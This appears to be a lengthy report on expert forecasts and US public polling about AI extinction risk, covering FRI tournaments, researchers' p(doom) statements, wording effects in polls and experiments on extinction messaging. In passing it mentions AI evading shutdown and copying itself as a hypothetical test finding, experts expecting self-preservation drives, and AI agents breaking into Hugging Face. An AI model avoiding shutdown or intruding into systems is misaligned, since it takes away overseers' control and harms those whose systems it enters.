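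Evidence about opinion since the summer of 2026 is limited. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a survey of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in early October. Of those surveyed, 30.4% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. The sample was small, and a "major risk" need not mean extinction. The 25 leading researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were also divided over whether an intelligence explosion is coming.

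(Language models give about the same answer as people. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting AI Impacts' question to 241 of them. They have probably read a good deal about the human surveys, so this hardly counts as a second opinion.)

### The persuasion tournament

People who are good at building AI may not be good at predicting its effects. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit that studies prediction, tried to combine the two skills in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar subjects. From June to October they made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and read the arguments of people who disagreed. FRI offered prizes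 for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as high. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and about 2%. (News reports sometimes give only one side of this. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, for instance, says that the tournament put the risk of extinction near 3%.)

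Months of argument barely narrowed the gap between the superforecasters and the specialists in AI risk. One explanation is that the superforecasters didn't know enough about AI to appreciate the danger. Another is that people who already fear AI are more likely to become specialists in its risks. The superforecasters have the better forecasting record, but mostly on questions settled within a year or two, and no forecaster has a track record on questions about human extinction.

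FRI then ran a smaller, more intensive study, which it published in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. For eight weeks, 11 people who were worried about AI debated 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

The researchers also asked what could happen by 2030 that would bring the groups closer together. The best candidate was a finding by independent testers that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but learning whether this would happen was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap. The groups were much closer about the distant future. Asked by FRI about a wider range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, the worried group put the probability at 40% and the sceptics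 at 30%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would become powerful, and the sceptics were far from confident that it would turn out well.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

If the dispute is largely about speed, it matters who has predicted AI progress better. In 2025 FRI checked the tournament's short-term forecasts and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all subjects. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. One of these results was an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%.

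This weakens the parts of the sceptics' case that depend on slow AI progress. It doesn't show that the specialists were right about extinction, because a person can correctly predict that an AI will win a mathematics medal and still be wrong about what a very capable AI would do. FRI found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of existential risk.

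Since then FRI has set up a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose predictions it can check as they come due. Portfolio reports that the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. But the experts disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites a 2025 survey by the panel's researchers on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved mathematical questions, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81% or more, and another quarter at around 30% or less. OpenAI has since claimed a proof on one of those problems, concerning the Navier–Stokes equations. If mathematicians accept it, the second group's estimates will have been far too low.

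In late spring 2026 FRI also asked how likely AI was to cause a disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. Bloomberg considers FRI's surveys the best attempt at an answer so far. It concluded that AI probably won't kill everyone, but that the odds remain worryingly high.

The panel's results are easy to misread, and FRI itself misreported one of them. It had asked experts to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had made "rapid" progress. The average answer was 23%, which FRI first reported as if it were the probability of rapid progress. But an expert who was sure that progress would be slow would also have answered 23% if she expected that share of the panel to call it rapid. FRI corrected the wording after a reader complained, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the forum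 post announcing the panel.

People have long joked that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. The review of forecasting methods describes some evidence for this from a limited set of past predictions, which tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when people made them. The AI Impacts surveys have fit this pattern only recently. Researchers estimated in 2016 that machines able to do every task were 45 years away, and in 2024 that they were 18 years away.

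### Whether knowing the arguments makes people worry

Specialists in AI risk know the arguments for it better than most AI researchers do. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out how much this difference in familiarity matters. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were safety researchers.

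He found two clusters of opinion. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they misbehave, and that people exaggerate the catastrophic risks. People in the other cluster see AI as an agent that may escape control, and expect advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

About 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That statement is fairly easy to agree with, and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements.

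Many respondents did not know AI safety terms. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. (Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but his own tables contradict this.) Respondents less familiar with such terms tended to worry less. Of those who knew "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

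Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. That may be true, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers and take jobs in AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded his study, and even a few such people can create a link between familiarity and worry. Suppose 30 of 100 other experts know a term, and half of those who know it and half of those who don't are worried. If ten safety researchers join the sample, all worried and all familiar with the term, then 25 of the 40 people who know it are worried (62.5%), compared with 50% of those who don't, even though learning the term changed nobody's mind.

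Field also ran a better test, randomly giving each respondent one of four short texts to see whether reading it changed their minds. The texts included a piece by Stuart Russell on alignment and, for comparison, a Wired article on AI misuse that doesn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly overall, but the data were too weak to show that the reading had an effect. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, and reading an excerpt for five minutes is very different from studying a subject, so longer study might still persuade people.

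The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also modest, at −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. And 51% of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AIs, so many had reached the idea without knowing the term. Thorstad, by contrast, knew Carlsmith's argument well enough to review it and still gave its conclusion a tiny probability. Learning about the risks probably makes some people more concerned, and concerned people are probably more likely to learn about them, but a single survey can't separate the two effects.

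### Why p(doom) figures don't compare

The public figures from individual researchers are harder to interpret than the surveys, because each person picks the question as well as the answer. These are some statements from 2026:

| Who | Probability | Of what | By when, and on what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | within ten years |
| Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research | maybe 20% | AI misalignment stops you from living normally | within one year |
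| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | human extinction | within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | human extinction | no date given |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | at least 10% | human extinction | no date given |

The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Hubinger made his estimate while supporting Coxon's warning. Shlegeris gave his in November, in response to the AI Futures Project's new forecast. His 20% is higher than Hubinger's 10% and covers one year rather than ten, but Wennerberg quotes him as counting "collateral damage", for example from bioweapons or a major war, as well as being dead or enslaved. Someone could consistently hold both views if they thought that a terrible disruption was quite likely within a year but that people would probably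 survive it.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Williams's 70% figure from a news report. The figure assumes no regulation or slowdown. If he thought there was an even chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would cut the risk to 10%, his overall estimate would be 40%. A headline that gave the 70% without the condition would then nearly double his overall estimate.

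People also differ in how much they defer to others. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that his own impression of the risk was above 50%, but that he would put it at 10–20% after taking other people's views into account. If everyone reports an estimate adjusted in this way, combining the estimates counts some of the same views several times. Some experts warn of the risk without giving a number. In September, Paul Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

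The people who volunteer a figure aren't a fair sample either. Irving and Nanda gave theirs in interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research filmed with current and former staff of AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admits its sample isn't representative, because it found people through its own contacts and those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

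Surveys can have the same trouble with definitions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study by MIT researchers, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over several rounds and saw one another's reasoning between rounds. They judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But IDM explains that the study's definition of a catastrophe included $100 billion of losses, a threshold Hurricane Katrina would meet.

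### The international scientific reports

Governments have also asked scientists to set out what they can agree on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributions from more than 100 experts, gives no p(doom). It says that current systems lack the abilities that loss of control would require but are improving in relevant ones, such as working on their own for long periods. The report came out in February, before the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved several of those abilities.

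The United Nations' scientific panel of 40 experts, which the General Assembly created in 2025, defines loss of control more loosely than the International AI Safety Report does. A scientist could therefore believe that loss of control has already happened by the panel's definition and still agree with the report that no existing system is capable of it by the stricter one.

Reports like these include only what a large and varied group of authors will agree to, so they are more useful for facts about today's systems than for the odds of a catastrophe. A hundred authors whose estimates of those odds range from 0.1% to 90% can agree that expert opinion varies, but they are unlikely to agree on a figure.

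## What opinion polls show about public fear

Opinion polls are evidence of what the public believes about AI risk, but very weak evidence of whether the public is right. Most respondents don't know how AI systems work, unlike the AI researchers who estimate the chance of extinction. Many have also never thought about human extinction before being polled, so a small change in the question can change the result a lot.

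### The same question since 2023

Our World in Data, a research website, notes that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI is rare. On extinction, the most useful series comes from the polling company YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". These are the shares who said they were very or somewhat concerned:

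- 3 April 2023: 46% of 20,810 adults, according to YouGov (2023).
- 7–11 April 2023: 46% of 1,000 adult citizens, in a second poll by YouGov.
- March 2025: 37%, and June 2025: 43%, both from YouGov (2025).
- 31 March–2 April 2026: 45% of 1,099 adult citizens, from YouGov's *AI* (2026).

YouGov ran the second poll because critics said that questions early in the first one had primed people. In the first poll, YouGov asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence and mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity" before asking about extinction. In the second, it dropped the question about intelligence, moved the one about risks to the end, and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did. The result hardly changed, so the priming probably did not matter much, although YouGov made several changes at once and their effects could have cancelled out.

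The total was therefore about the same in spring 2026 as in spring 2023, although AI had become far more capable in between. The dip in 2025 is harder to interpret. The June poll has a margin of error of about four points. If the March poll's was similar, the margin of error on the difference between them is nearly six points, only just smaller than the rise from 37% to 43%.

Liberals have become more concerned, however, while conservatives' concern has barely changed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in September 2026. If liberals are 30% of the population and nobody else changed, their rise alone would have lifted the total from 46% to about 52%.

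Much of this gap may be recent. In the poll at the start of April 2026, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But party is not the same as ideology, so we can't tell from the April figures exactly when liberals changed their minds.

### How wording changes the answer

Other pollsters who asked Americans similar questions in 2026 got very different results. The lowest figure comes from a poll for the magazine The Argument, discussed in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The highest comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* asked about AI taking control rather than about extinction. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) gives details of a poll by the news organisation Politico.

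| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Respondents | What they said about AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 28 February–2 March | 1,004 registered voters | Extremely or very concerned that it will eventually take control of humans | 52% |
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April | 1,099 adult citizens | Very or somewhat concerned that it will cause the end of the human race | 45% |
| The Argument, from Jain | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of it | 27% |
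| Politico, from Blaze Media | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | Almost certain to destroy humanity, or a significant or moderate risk of it | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University | published 30 September | adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

Much of the spread comes from how much a person has to believe to be counted. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, the median answer in the latest AI Impacts survey of researchers, could tell YouGov and Quinnipiac that she is very concerned. She could also tell Politico that the risk is moderate or significant, but she would tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely. With the same belief, she would be counted in three of these rows but not the fourth.

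The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. A father may be very concerned about his daughter drowning because it would be so terrible, even if he doesn't expect it to happen. Another person might think the event is improbable and so say he isn't concerned. YouGov's question doesn't separate how likely people think extinction is from how much they would mind it.

Quinnipiac's question is easier to say yes to than YouGov's, because an AI "could potentially threaten" human survival without ever doing any harm, while YouGov's question refers to AI that "will cause the end of the human race". The available answers matter too. In YouGov's April poll, 18% said they were not sure, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Leaving out YouGov's unsure respondents raises the concerned share from 45% to 54%, which would account for about a third of the gap between the two polls if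 unsure people would have split like everyone else once pressed.

The Fox News poll seems to have left out a middle option. 52% of respondents said they were extremely or very concerned and 47% said they were not very or not at all concerned, so anyone who was somewhat concerned would have had to choose a stronger or weaker answer.

Politico's 63% combines the 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 26% who saw a moderate one. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63% said AI "could destroy humanity one day". The summary is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that most Americans expect this to happen, when these polls suggest that roughly a fifth to a quarter do.

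#### Whether people became more afraid during 2026

Some of the difference between these polls may reflect a real change in opinion. Fox News, YouGov and The Argument finished their polls before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Politico and Quinnipiac ran theirs after AI researchers' warnings in September. The two later polls have the highest figures, but their questions were also the easiest to agree with.

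Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after the summer, which helps separate the effect of timing from that of wording. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. So the summer's events did not turn the public against AI in general, although people could have become more afraid of extinction without changing their minds about daily life. The rise among liberals in YouGov's series suggests that some people did become more afraid of extinction.

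#### Naming a cause

People also worry more about extinction when the pollster names a possible cause. In April 2023, 43% told YouGov they were concerned about the end of the human race when the question named no cause, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, because the first question already covers extinction by nuclear weapons. YouGov links the gap to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. Naming AI in any poll question probably has some of the same effect.

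Some people also give answers with very little thought. In the same poll, 25% were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion wiping out humanity, and one person in ten was concerned about all nine of the causes on YouGov's list. AI came fifth on that list at 46%, behind nuclear weapons and world war (both 66%), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let people choose up to three of the most likely causes of extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war.

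### What people are afraid of

People can fear that AI will end humanity without believing the argument that a very capable AI would turn against people. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Stuart Russell has given a similar ranking for the next year or two. Many of the 73% who are concerned about human survival may therefore be thinking of terrorists or governments rather than a machine with its own goals.

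People worry much more about several other harms from AI than about extinction. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 63% were very concerned about misleading deepfakes, 54% about the loss of privacy and 45% about the replacement of human jobs. Only 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race. Far more AI researchers are also seriously concerned about false information than about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

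General unease about AI has grown more clearly than fear of extinction. YouGov found that the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in April 2026. Worry about jobs is a large part of this unease. TechSpot's *Pew survey* reports that 71% of Americans told the Pew Research Center in June 2026 that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier.

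### How fast people want AI to develop

Most Americans want AI companies to slow down, but how many say so depends on the choices a poll gives them. When Quinnipiac offered four choices, 30% said companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety and 47% said they should slow down, so 77% wanted a slower pace. Politico asked about pausing the development of more advanced models, and 48% were in favour, while 31% wanted development to continue. The two results are compatible because someone who wants companies to slow down without stopping has no obvious answer to Politico's question.

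Support for safety rules is even broader. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. People may find this easy to support because the question mentions no drawback except delay. Some supporters might object if the rules raised the price of a product they use or let a Chinese company get ahead.

YouGov tested this sort of wording effect in April 2023, shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. It randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about the pause:

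- A plain question got 57% support.
- A version that cited the technology leaders and their fears got 61%.
- A version that added the critics' reply, that the letter overstated the risks and threatened useful research, got 60%.

YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect. But it split 1,000 people into three groups of about 333, and with groups that small, a difference of less than about seven points could easily be chance. The test rules out a large effect but not a modest one.

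A bigger difference appeared between the two April polls. The version that cited the technology leaders got 69% support in the first and 61% in the second, and the first poll was so large that chance is an unlikely explanation. The order of the questions may have mattered, or the letter may have been fresher in people's minds during the first poll. Politico asked about something different, so its 48% doesn't show that support for a pause has fallen since then.

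### Fear and votes

In The Argument's poll, over a quarter of voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters polled expected extinction but did not prioritize AI.

From these figures, voters who think AI will probably kill everyone seem hardly any more likely than other voters to treat it as a priority. If 27% of voters expect extinction and 25% expect it without naming AI as a top issue, then about 2% expect it and name AI as a top issue. That is roughly 7% of those who expect extinction. About 4% of all voters name AI as a top issue without expecting extinction, which is between 5% and 6% of the remaining 73%. Rounding makes these estimates rough.

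The headline's claim that these voters "don't care" is only one possible explanation. Some may have given an answer they don't really believe, as the people who worry about aliens perhaps did. Others may think extinction is far off, or that no politician will prevent it. According to the Pew Research Center (2026), 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy in July, which makes it hard for them to vote on the issue. A voter who can name only two issues may also put this month's rent first.

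Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for people as long as they don't see AI's effects in their own lives. YouGov's April poll gives this some support, since 61% thought AI would affect society a lot but only 19% thought it would affect their own lives a lot. In the same discussion, his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it might take a crisis to make AI a leading issue.

The summer brought something like a crisis, but AI did not become a leading issue before the congressional elections on 3 November. In May, 1% of likely voters in closely fought districts had named AI as the top priority for Congress in Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026). The autumn polls asked different questions, so they can't show whether that 1% grew, but other issues dominated all of them:

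- On 8 October, Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, reported for Pew that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote.
- On 29 October, Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported for Gallup that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities.
- EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that the polling group AP-NORC found the economy and living costs well ahead of AI.
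- On election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important problem and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to Mediafax's *Americanii s-au întors împotriva lui Trump*, a Romanian account of an Associated Press poll.

*Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the last days of the campaign, in which the top voting issues were the cost of living (48%), democratic norms (26%) and immigration (13%). AI was therefore the top issue for at most 13% of voters, a share that also covers every other subject, including abortion, crime and healthcare.

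In the same poll, 42% said limiting the construction of AI data centres was very important or the most important issue. People can call any number of issues very important, so this figure isn't comparable with the others. But it suggests AI may influence votes more through local disputes over land, water and electricity than through fear of extinction.

### Party, age and country

By September, people on the left were more worried than people on the right in every poll that reported results by political affiliation. In the Politico poll, 72% of 2024 Democratic voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 61% of Republican voters. The gap came mostly from people who saw a "significant" risk, since 17% of both groups thought destruction almost certain. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a wider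 gap on a broader question, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

The pattern was different six months earlier. Fox News found in early March that the voters most concerned about AI taking control of humans included the very conservative (63%) and Republicans in general (58%). Perhaps losing control worries conservatives more than extinction does, or perhaps Democrats overtook Republicans in concern over the summer. The first explanation seems at least partly right, because a YouGov poll that month already found more concern about extinction among Democrats (46%) than Republicans (37%). YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without mentioning AI.

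The age gap in concern about extinction has closed. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among people aged 65 and over. In April 2026, the figures were 43% and 44%. Each age group had a few hundred respondents, so the results are uncertain, but a 30-point gap is too large to disappear by chance. Because concern fell among young people and rose among older people, the overall share could stay the same even though many people presumably changed their minds.

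McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report for Pew that young adults' concern about AI in daily life has continued to rise. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) adds that their excitement has fallen. Young adults may now worry more about finding a first job than about human extinction.

People of different incomes and races differ mainly in how strongly they feel. In YouGov's April poll, 22% of people with family incomes below $50,000 were very concerned about extinction, compared with 15% of those above $100,000. The figures were 27% for Hispanic, 25% for Black and 14% for white respondents. Adding those who were somewhat concerned brings these three groups nearly level, at 43% to 47%.

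All these figures are American. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising worry after the September warnings, but this was worry about AI's impact in general. Other countries may not share the American political split, since it may have a lot to do with who is president.

### Whether using AI makes people more worried

In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. This gap may be due to age rather than to seeing what AI can do, because frequent users in early 2023 were probably younger than other people, and the young were more worried.

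Suppose that using AI has no effect on concern, and that 60% of young people and 30% of old people are concerned. If 80% of frequent users and 20% of people who never use AI are young, then 54% of frequent users and 36% of non-users will be concerned. Age alone would produce a gap of 18 points, which is most of the 26 that YouGov found. Consistent with this explanation, users and non-users were equally worried about nuclear weapons, and so were young and old.

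Frequent users are not more negative about AI in general. In June 2025, YouGov found that 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to be good for society and 27% expected it to be bad. This is consistent with the earlier result, because a person can expect AI to do a lot of good and still think there is some chance that it ends in disaster, as many people who work at AI companies do.

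The definition of a user also matters. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of very liberal Americans had tried AI, compared with 61% of the very conservative, but only 18% of the very liberal used it regularly, compared with 28% of the very conservative. Users would therefore include proportionally more liberals than nonusers if everyone who had tried AI counted, but more conservatives if only regular users did. Since liberals are now more afraid of extinction, the two definitions could easily give opposite answers about whether users are more afraid than nonusers. AI use can also change quickly. In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), the share of Americans who never used AI rose from 16% in February and March to 21% in June and July.

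Explanations of why liberals became more worried face the same difficulty. Between 2023 and September 2026, they could have read AI researchers' warnings, watched Bernie Sanders propose a ban on superintelligence and Donald Trump reject one, or lost work to a chatbot. Their other concerns about AI also grew. In an Associated Press poll cited by Common Dreams, two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment in September 2026, up from about half in 2025. So liberals may have turned against AI as a whole, and their fear of extinction may have risen with their other concerns, even if few of them found the argument for extinction risk more convincing than before.

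Fewer people may have changed their minds than the figures suggest, because YouGov questioned different samples in 2023 and 2026, and people can change how they describe their politics. If some moderates who already feared AI began to call themselves liberals, the liberal figure would rise even if nobody's view of AI had changed. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would show whether this had happened. Testing whether a particular warning frightens people requires a randomised experiment.

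## What experiments show about messages of extinction

An experiment can show whether a warning about AI changes people's minds, because the researchers choose at random who reads it. Readers and non-readers should then be alike apart from chance differences, which get smaller as the groups get larger, so a sizeable gap in their later answers is probably due to the warning. A survey can't show this effect, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read warnings about it.

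A warning can affect three things:

- belief, or how likely people think extinction is
- worry, or how much the prospect troubles them
- willingness to act, for example by signing a petition or writing to a politician.

A change in someone's beliefs, feelings or actions need not change the other two. A nurse might read an article, raise her estimate of the risk from 1% to 5%, and feel uneasy for an evening, but never write to her MP because she can't see what her MP could do about it.

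Researchers have run few experiments on messages of extinction. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. Only 12.4% used survey experiments, and hardly any of the empirical work dealt with AGI.

### The distraction claim

A common complaint about extinction messages is that they draw attention away from present harms. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, *Nature*'s editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested that this might happen because stories about AGI are vivid and easy to tell, even though the greatest risk may not lie there.

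According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms into two steps. The first is that such talk has effects such as more hype and investment, and the second is that those effects distract people from dealing with present harms. Either step could fail. For instance, ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the alarm, in which case the alarm need not have caused the investment. However, technology executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could well distract from present harms.

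The claim covers both what ordinary people care about and how governments, companies and funders spend their time and money. Experiments have tested only the part about ordinary people.

### Hoes and Gilardi's test

The best test comes from two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total:

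- Study 1, in February, had 3,000 Americans.
- Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.
- Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited people through Prolific, a website that supplies participants for research. They balanced the samples for gender and ideology.

Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across the three topics.

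Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits in up to three ways: whether AI would or could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened.

The catastrophe headlines made people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a point. On a ten-point scale in Study 3, the rise was 0.31, which is proportionally smaller and could be due to chance.

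If the distraction claim were right about ordinary people, the same headlines should have lowered their ratings of immediate harms. These are the changes that Hoes and Gilardi found:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI can cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI can cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
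| Likely within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likely within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Significant if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Significant if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a large change. The adjustment is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. Even if headlines had no effect, testing them all at the usual 5% level would produce three or four false alarms on average.

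Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only one that is clearly larger than chance would explain. Reading about catastrophe may make people a little more suspicious of AI in general.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Study 3 used the same question with a larger sample and found no fall. Judging by its P value, that result would be hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points. The studies differed in ways that might matter, since half the participants in Study 2 were British and each participant rated only one example of each kind of risk. Even so, a fall found in Study 2 but not in the larger Study 3 is weak evidence of distraction.

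People also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whatever they had read, much as they do in opinion polls.

#### What the test leaves out

Hoes and Gilardi describe their results as being about concern, but the three ratings are closer to measures of belief. They also asked some participants to support or sign a petition, but their article doesn't report those results.

Readers can also rate extinction and biased software at eight out of ten each, without having to choose between them. But a parliamentary committee with time for 20 hearings a year can't add one on superintelligence without dropping something else. Its members could become more worried about both risks and still spend less time on present harms. Funders with fixed budgets face the same choice.

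Hoes qualified the conclusion in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites researchers who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made well-documented harms less visible.

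Researchers cannot easily run randomized experiments on how parliaments respond to warnings of extinction. They could instead compare committee agendas and grants before and after a prominent warning, though other events would make the results harder to interpret. Years of repeated headlines could affect ordinary people differently from five headlines read in one sitting.

### Which warnings make people willing to act

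#### Social Change Lab's trial

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a preregistered trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the researchers scored participants' willingness to act after they read about different harms from AI. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38, and human extinction 14, the lowest of all.

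The top score of exactly 100 suggests that these scores, which are easy to mistake for percentages, are relative to the most effective topic. The post doesn't explain how Social Change Lab calculated them. Suppose willingness to act averaged 3 on a five-point scale among people who read nothing, 3.5 among those who read about the environment, and 3.07 among those who read about extinction. If the environmental gain counted as 100, extinction would score 14, although the two groups of readers differed by less than half a point.

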